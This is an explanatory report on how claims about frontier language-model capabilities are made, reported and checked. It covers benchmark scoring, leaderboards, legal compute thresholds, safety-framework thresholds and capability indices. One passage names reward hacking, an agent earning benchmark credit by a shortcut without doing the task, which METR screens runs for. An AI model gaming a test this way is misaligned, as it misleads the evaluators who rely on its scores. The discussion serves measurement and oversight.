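# Frontier capabilities of large language models: how they are defined and how claims about them are verified

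## What a capability claim is and how it reaches the public

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to follow instructions and work through a problem before answering. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. With each new model, the developer announces what it can do, such as solving harder mathematics than the previous model or filling in forms on a screen without help. Such a statement is a capability claim. A capability is something that a model, or a system built on it, can do under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can look strong or weak depending on the tasks, the tools and how successes are counted.

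### Models, agents and tests

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. In each round, the model receives a picture or description of the situation and chooses an action, then other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. A computer-use agent, for example, receives screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolls and keystrokes.

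Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well an agent does this. OSWorld is a benchmark for computer use. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each OSWorld task as consisting of a written instruction, a saved copy of a desktop in its starting state, and a script that inspects the computer at the end. The agent has a limited number of steps. The script checks only the computer's final state, so how the agent reached it doesn't affect the score.

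The harness is the software around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Most official runs on OSWorld 2.0 let the agent work only through the screen. The harness in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the agent type commands directly into the machine. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when the announcement names only the model.

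The research group XLANG Lab introduced the newer benchmark in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. To do this, it has to read the right amount off messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, react to a new email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency in the records. The script then goes through a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

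There are two ways to turn those checkpoints into a score. Strict (or binary) completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. The best run that XLANG Lab reported, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

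### Who makes the claims and who checks them

The developer builds the model and usually runs the first tests. A result that the developer publishes is a self-reported score. The benchmark author writes the tasks and the scoring rule. Independent evaluators, such as the research group Epoch AI, run tests or collect results for models they did not build. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models mostly for dangerous abilities. Regulators decide what developers must document or disclose. Users pay for the model and can seldom afford to repeat a long test.

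These roles overlap. Two companies, Simular and Snorkel AI, co-authored the benchmark OSWorld 2.0. Simular also builds an agent and reports its score on the benchmark. Steel.dev, which ranks agents by their published scores, notes this beside the agent's entry. Snorkel runs other companies' models and publishes the results on its own leaderboard, *Computer Use*. Independent evaluators need access to models on terms they can accept. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions.

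### One claim on its way to a headline

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was the best in the world at using a computer. OpenAI based this claim on a score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark.

The test was narrower than that. OpenAI used only the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, and it counted checkpoints within tasks, so the 72.6% score includes partial credit. It published the best result from any effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI ran the test in its research environment or through its programming interface, where output can differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. The accompanying speed figure, roughly 40 minutes per task against 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a simulation.

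OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes all of this, but only in the label of a table row and in the notes below the tables. The running text gives only "72.6%" and "OSWorld 2.0", under a heading that calls Astra the world's best computer use model. The table has no strict completion rate. It also has a dash in place of a score for Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had reported 77.9% for that model two days earlier. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, and that it wanted scores from the official settings. That is a decent reason to leave the number out, but the row is then a poor basis for "world's best" because it has no score for a leading rival.

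Developers publish fuller accounts of their testing in a system card, a long document that comes out with the model and deals largely with safety. Anthropic's 77.9% comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and the related model Mythos 5.1. A card can change after the news coverage is over. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's values on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. By then the wrong values had been public for nearly three weeks. The tested model can also differ from the product people use. OpenAI ran the card's tests of safe responses on the model without the safeguards that surround it in ordinary use.

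On a leaderboard the scores from all these documents land in a single column. These are some of the entries that Steel.dev lists for OSWorld 2.0:

| System | Partial score | Strict completion | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
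| Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own harness |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors, official settings |

Steel.dev ranks entries by partial score and tells readers to check the note on each row before comparing ranks. That advice is sound but easy to overlook in a ranked list. The order also depends on which score is used. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is eighth on the full list by partial score, but second among the entries that also have a strict score. Epoch AI charts strict completion instead, so a launch figure like Astra's, which counts only checkpoints, does not belong on such a chart.

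By the time the number reached the press, the remaining conditions were gone. TechRadar reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentioned neither the offline tasks nor the partial scoring. Most people would take this to mean that Astra finishes about 73 computer tasks out of 100. It almost certainly finishes far fewer. On the leaderboards of Steel.dev and Snorkel AI, systems with partial scores between 66% and 74% completed somewhere between 28% and 39% of the tasks. If Astra is like them, it completes about a third, though the offline tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* has no test result in its headline, which ends with the words "Now in the AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people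 at most intellectual work.)

OpenAI also changed its own wording. A week after the launch, it published a second page aimed at businesses, *GPT-6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, where it described Astra as "the world's best model for complex work".

### Which tests the developers choose

Developers decide which benchmarks to include in their model announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) were the first to count these choices, in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, which covers 2025. They used a public ranking of chatbots and Stanford University's list of notable models to select 11 prominent developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. They then read the main announcement of each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They merged variants of the same test and, for the analysis, treated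 different sizes of one model as a single release. Of the 139 releases, 112 came with at least one benchmark.

The list contained 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared only in one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what a given test measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills.

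Baack and his co-authors conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve mainly to tell a story of progress. Marketing is probably part of it, but the counts alone do not prove their conclusion. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which share few tests with text models, and a benchmark released late in 2025 had little time to appear twice. Whatever the cause, readers will find it hard to compare models, because on most of these benchmarks no second developer announced a result of its own that year.

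The study also tracked who writes the benchmarks. Across the whole sample, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers used, industry's share was 64.5%. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's results on a benchmark it had fully or partly created. A company may well be best placed to write a hard test of, say, database work, but it also knows beforehand what its model is good at.

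Because the data cover only one year, they show a shift toward industry between the older and newer benchmarks that developers were using in 2025, but not how announcements have changed over time. Baack and colleagues left out system cards and technical papers, where developers may report a fuller and more uniform set of results. Only one of the three researchers sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, while the others reviewed the choices. This weakens the findings about which abilities are popular but doesn't affect the counts of benchmarks and releases.

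### Four different claims

"Astra can use a computer" could mean that it has done so successfully once, that it does so reliably, that it does so better than other models, or that people benefit when it does. Announcements switch between these meanings, and each requires different evidence.

A single success is enough to establish some achievements. A correct proof, for example, stays correct however many attempts failed before it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Such examples don't show how likely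 a model is to solve the next problem, because developers tend to announce the attempts that worked.

A model's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among four, and the lower one applies to everyone else. Success is also less likely when a job has several parts. If each of four parts independently has an 88% chance of coming out right, all four do so only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

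The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴). The actual figure is much lower because Sol fails some tasks repeatedly, and retrying those helps little.

A model can beat all its rivals and still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 led OSWorld 2.0 by completing a fifth of the tasks. A model can also lead on one test and trail on another. OpenAI's release post introduces Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but a table in the same post gives its score on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the evaluator Artificial Analysis, as 61.2, against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's November model, at its highest setting, first of 74 for intelligence.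 The model is also the most expensive of the 73 ranked on cost, at $26.54 per task, and takes 44 minutes per task, so a buyer with thousands of routine jobs might sensibly choose a much lower-ranked model.

The last kind is a claim of benefit, meaning a claim that using the model improves an outcome people care about, such as their health, their learning or the amount of work they get done. At Astra's launch, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, spoke to reporters of "bringing real value to people every day", as Fortune (2026) reported. That may be true, but the OSWorld script inspects the final state of a computer, and the figure of 40 minutes per task compares Astra with an older model, not with an office worker. Finding out whether workers benefit requires comparing people who use the system with similar people who do not, and counting the time users spend checking its work,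 because finding one wrong amount in an otherwise correct expense claim could take longer than filling in the form.

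## How companies and laws define the frontier

A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. Industry associations need a firmer definition to decide whom to admit, and governments need one to tell companies which duties apply to their next models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven models as the frontier in May 2026, one from each of seven companies. The list runs from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models to Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. It gives no cut-off for how far a model may trail the leader and still be included.

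### Comparing a model with its rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund through membership fees. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that beats every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. On December 5, 2026, for example, a model had to beat only those already in wide use on December 5, 2025, so it could qualify even if it was the tenth best in the world. The comparison excludes models that a developer keeps for internal use, however strong they are. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad so that more companies could take part in its work.

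Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts inspect the safety claims of leading developers. Their rule for which developers to inspect covers any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It differs from the Forum's rule mainly by including systems as well as models, so a company that builds an agent on another company's model could be a frontier developer without having trained a frontier model.

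Under a rule tied to the calendar, the number of models that qualify depends on the speed of progress. Many models beat last year's best when scores rise quickly, but very few do when scores stall, as Brundage and his co-authors point out. Both rules also leave open which benchmarks to use and how to weigh a win on one against a loss on another. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in a single year of announcements, so a developer near the boundary could probably choose benchmarks that put its model on whichever side it prefers.

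The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 accepted a narrower wording. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu. The text requires frontier AI to "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", with no allowance for models a few months behind. The commitments apply only to frontier AI so, read literally, they don't cover a signatory's best model if it trails the leaders.

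All these definitions also leave out specialized models. Brundage and colleagues admit that a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general benchmarks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers such models, along with agents and robots, and deliberately sets no threshold for size or computing power. But it also has no test for what counts as "at the frontier of capability", so the maker of almost any leading niche product could claim the label.

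### Counting the computation used in training

Legislators have mostly preferred to count training compute, the number of calculations that went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication, for instance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the total is usually proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

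training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at almost exactly that level, 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts as one with "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal law match this definition. New York's RAISE Act originally had a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a clause on models derived from larger ones, but legislators replaced both with California's language in March 2026.

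A small company avoids the duties tied to the revenue test even if it pays for one enormous training run. Developers of two identical models can therefore have different duties if their revenues differ.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP goes back to an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It was meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce had worked out something better. No model on the market had reached it at the time, and Maldonado names Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first to do so. She cites projections by Epoch AI of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Sexton, also drawing on Epoch AI, puts at least 30 models above the European threshold already by June 2025.

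A compute threshold can also miss strong models, because training methods improve and a given level of performance takes less compute each year. The drafters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, anticipated this. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that clause and instead limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen below that limit.

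Distillation lets a developer skip much of the computation by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability. The European Commission partly addresses this by treating everything a developer derives from one large training run as the same model. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

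Legal thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computation a model uses while answering. Turning up a model's effort setting can improve its answers without adding to the training total, so two models on the same side of a threshold can perform very differently depending on how much computation the user pays for with each question. Brundage and colleagues raise a related problem with rules that count only the compute used in pre-training, the initial learning from large amounts of data. Such rules miss reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success, and which has become more important. The EU's rule avoids this problem because it covers cumulative training compute.

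The case for compute is mostly practical. Developers reserve hardware in advance and know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, but they can't run benchmarks until there is a model to test. *Legal Considerations* adds that regulators can verify the number and that developers find it hard to manipulate. A court would surely rather settle a dispute over a count of operations than one over two benchmark scores with different grading rules. Still, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either step can introduce errors. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, concludes that compute works at best as a first filter for models that may need a closer look. The Forum's members have an interest in light rules, but the evidence supports them on this point.

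### How a developer can contest the European label

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this threshold is not part of the definition.

A developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may argue in the same notification that its model should exceptionally be left out of the category.

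The burden of proof is on the developer. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's size, training data and expected tools. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to meet this burden than one at 9 × 10²⁵.

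A developer can't cite safeguards, such as plans to block dangerous requests, to argue that its model shouldn't be classed as having systemic risk. Those safeguards are part of how it meets its duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

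The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, based on criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission expects the standard for "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve. A model trained today with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may be ordinary, and this procedure lets its developer argue this. In a launch post, a developer wants the highest score it can defend, but here a low score helps. Testing the model with few tools and little time to reason would easily produce a low score, so the Commission would have to look closely at elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance.

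A better-placed threshold would leave fewer models in dispute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, still sets it at 10²⁵. Enforcement has begun anyway. The EU's AI Office gained its powers on August 2 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

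### Thresholds for severe harm

A frontier capability, as described so far, is an ability that only the most advanced models have. In developers' published safety documents, the term usually refers to a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests of whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research by itself. These tests do not measure ordinary skills, such as how well a model explains fractions.

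Companies use the test results in their safety frameworks, which are policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company names a capability in advance, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. If a model has that capability, the company has to add protections or hold the model back. Most frameworks use capabilities because nobody has the accident data to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure for AI. With such data, a company could set a limit on the risk itself, as aviation regulators do with the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

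Testers often begin by comparing the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they may test the model for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as practical laboratory work. In the most demanding tests, novices attempt a simulated version of the threat with and without the model, and testers measure how much more often the novices succeed with it. Testing a claimed benefit requires the same kind of comparison between people with and without the model.

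The thresholds are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The scores depend on the researchers' criteria and judgment, and they cover only the written frameworks, which may be better or worse than a company's practice. It is easier to confirm that many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which leaves the company to decide whether its model has crossed them. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all relax their standards together.

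Beneficial abilities have no such thresholds, not even vague ones. In the Seoul commitments, the signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, give specific examples and check whether their models had crossed them. They also promised to develop frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", but set no level to reach and no test for this. The compute laws and the company frameworks don't set a level at which a model is good enough to teach or to advise a patient either. Medical and consumer law can require evidence for a particular product, whether or not its model is at the frontier.

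This is understandable, because a company has to know when to hold a model back, while customers can decide for themselves whether it is useful. But it leaves customers without an agreed level to compare an announcement with. A statement that a model has "reached a frontier capability threshold" may also be a warning about risk.

The two meanings also diverge over time. The frontier moves as the best models improve, but a threshold for helping with a biological weapon should stay fixed, so a model that left the frontier long ago can still exceed that threshold.

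### Two models under each definition

Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for intelligence in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3.

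| Definition | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum: beats all models in wide use for 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues: at most a year behind the best | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul commitments: matches the most advanced models | Yes | No, if read literally |
| EU: above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated | Almost certainly | Unclear without Moonshot's figures |
| California, New York and Illinois: above 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably | Unclear without Moonshot's figures |
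| Company thresholds for severe harm | Anthropic applies its own | No common threshold |

Raschka used benchmark scores from one firm, Artificial Analysis, and other tests might give a different gap. But the gap would have to be four times as long for Kimi to fall outside the frontier under either twelve-month rule.

Nobody outside the companies can apply the compute tests properly. Anthropic does not publish the training compute of its models. Fable 5.2 is very likely above the European threshold and probably above the American one, but this is inferred from a competitor's model, Grok 3, which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP almost two years earlier. Kimi's downloadable files show the number of parameters but not how many tokens the model was trained on. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, for example, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens, but an outsider would need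 the developer's records to know whether it was trained on that many. The American laws also have a revenue test, which Anthropic easily meets. Checking whether Moonshot meets it would require the company's accounts.

The European Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets. If Kimi were above the threshold, Moonshot could argue that the model doesn't match the leading ones because it is three months behind them. The guidelines don't specify how large a gap is enough, and a model this close to the top would have a weak case for an exception. Releasing the weights wouldn't help Moonshot, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk.

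The thresholds for harm are awkward for a different reason, which is that they vary between frameworks. Anthropic evidently considers some of its model's abilities hazardous, since it sells the model both as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos 5.2, for organizations that apply for access. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, and The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi's previous version had scored 33%. Whether 81% is too much depends on the framework, and Moonshot was not among the 16 companies on the Seoul list. Anyone with enough hardware can test Kimi without asking Moonshot, while testing Anthropic's model without its safeguards requires Anthropic's cooperation.

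## Measuring where the frontier lies

Saying that one model is three months behind another, or that it matches the most advanced ones, requires measuring the distance between them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a single benchmark can usually do this for only one to three years before it saturates, meaning that top models score too high for it to separate them. FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, saturated quickly. GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, solved 19% of the private set. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the hardest versions. When models fail so few problems, a handful of errors in the answer key could decide which of two models ranks first.

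For a fixed number of questions, making a test useful for longer makes it less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they all have about the same difficulty, the test detects small differences between models near that level but very little elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulty widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

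Benchmark scores also have no natural unit. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 80. If the test's author drops 70 easy questions that both models got right, A scores 67% and B scores 33%. A's lead has grown from 10 points to 33, though neither model has changed. A "ten-point gain" therefore means little to anyone who doesn't know the questions. Combined indices are meant to address this by putting all tests on a common scale, and time horizons by measuring in hours of human work.

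### Combined indices

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that may never have taken the same tests. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for questionnaires and exams. In its simplest form, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI puts a model in place of the person and a whole benchmark in place of the question. Since scores climb more steeply on some benchmarks than on others, each benchmark also has its own slope:

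expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Two results from Epoch AI's data illustrate how to estimate a benchmark's slope (s) and difficulty (D). GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.81 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 141.96 and scored 19%. Rearranging the formula gives s × (A − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which is −2.44 for the first model and −1.45 for the second. These values differ by 0.99 and the abilities (A) by 3.15 points, so the slope is 0.99 / 3.15 ≈ 0.315. The difficulty is then 141.96 + 1.45 / 0.315 ≈ 146.6, the ECI at which a model should solve half the problems.

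Two results are too few for a reliable estimate. If GPT-5 mini had scored 15% instead of 19%, the difficulty would have come out at 149.7. This example also assumes the models' abilities are already known, whereas Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. This works because different benchmarks have models in common. GPT-5 mini also scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition, so the competition must be much easier than FrontierMath, and a weak model that took only the competition can still be placed on the same scale.

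With a slope of 0.315, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.37, wherever the model starts, but the effect on its score depends on the starting point. On the example curve, going from the benchmark's difficulty to 5 points above it raises the score from 50% to 83%, while going from 15 to 20 points above it adds less than one percentage point. This flattening is saturation, and it is why the index depends on a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

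Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model at 174 is 5 points ahead of one at 169, but it would be wrong to call it 3% better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this lead equals about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week, and by November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The best score rises in jumps as new models are released, so a four-month lead doesn't mean that rivals need four months to catch up.

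Small differences in score may also be noise. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, described a change in November that lets Epoch AI state how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and her co-authors give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. A few weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Astra and Opus 5.5 joint first, with Fable 5.1 about three points behind at 166. A gap of that size is thus close to conclusive, though one of two tied models can still be somewhat more likely to be the more capable.

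These probabilities are only as reliable as the formula. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability, and the analyst must replace it with a slightly lower score. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index. On the example curve, a score of 99% puts a model about 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it about 22 points above. The other benchmarks in the index will dampen the effect, but it is largest for frontier models, because they saturate many tests.

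The index also has weaknesses that come from the scores it combines. Some of the scores come from developers, who may leave out bad results. Epoch AI partly offsets this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind than they look. A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model with a general ECI of 155 can perform in mathematics like one with an ECI of 160, and a highly specialized model may score low despite excelling at its specialty.

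So the index only partly solves the problem with units, though it does keep the comparison from depending on any one test's mix of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives special status to the Rasch model, a version of the formula in which every slope is the same. With equal slopes, the comparison between two models doesn't depend on which questions they answered. Epoch AI's benchmarks have different slopes, so the ECI fits the data better but lacks that guarantee. The chapter also warns that the data don't fully determine the choice of curve. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch the top of the scale, and then the step from 169 to 174 would no longer equal the step from 140 to 145.

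### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.

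The researchers then connect a model to tools, adjust the harness on a small set of practice tasks and run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. They check suspicious runs for reward hacking, meaning credit earned by a shortcut without doing the intended task. Finally, they fit a curve much like Epoch AI's, with the human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

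In this formula, t is the time a person needs for a task, H is the value of t at which the model succeeds on half of tasks, and b sets how fast the success rate falls with each doubling of t. METR reports H as the 50% horizon and takes the 80% horizon from the same curve.

A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% or 99% horizon. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. At four hours its odds are four to one, so its 80% horizon is four hours. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to one, which the model reaches only on tasks of about ten minutes. Someone told that this model "can do 16-hour tasks" might not realize that it would fail about half of them.

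GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The people in METR's tests were new to each project, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time.

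As METR's estimates have become longer, they have also become less precise. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and by Cotra's count Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the point where success falls to 50%, researchers need tasks that the model fails. When it fails few of even the longest tasks, that point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and one or two results can change the estimate a lot. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

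Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. A professional needs a full working week to attempt a 40-hour task, and may fail. The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. It wants tasks more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

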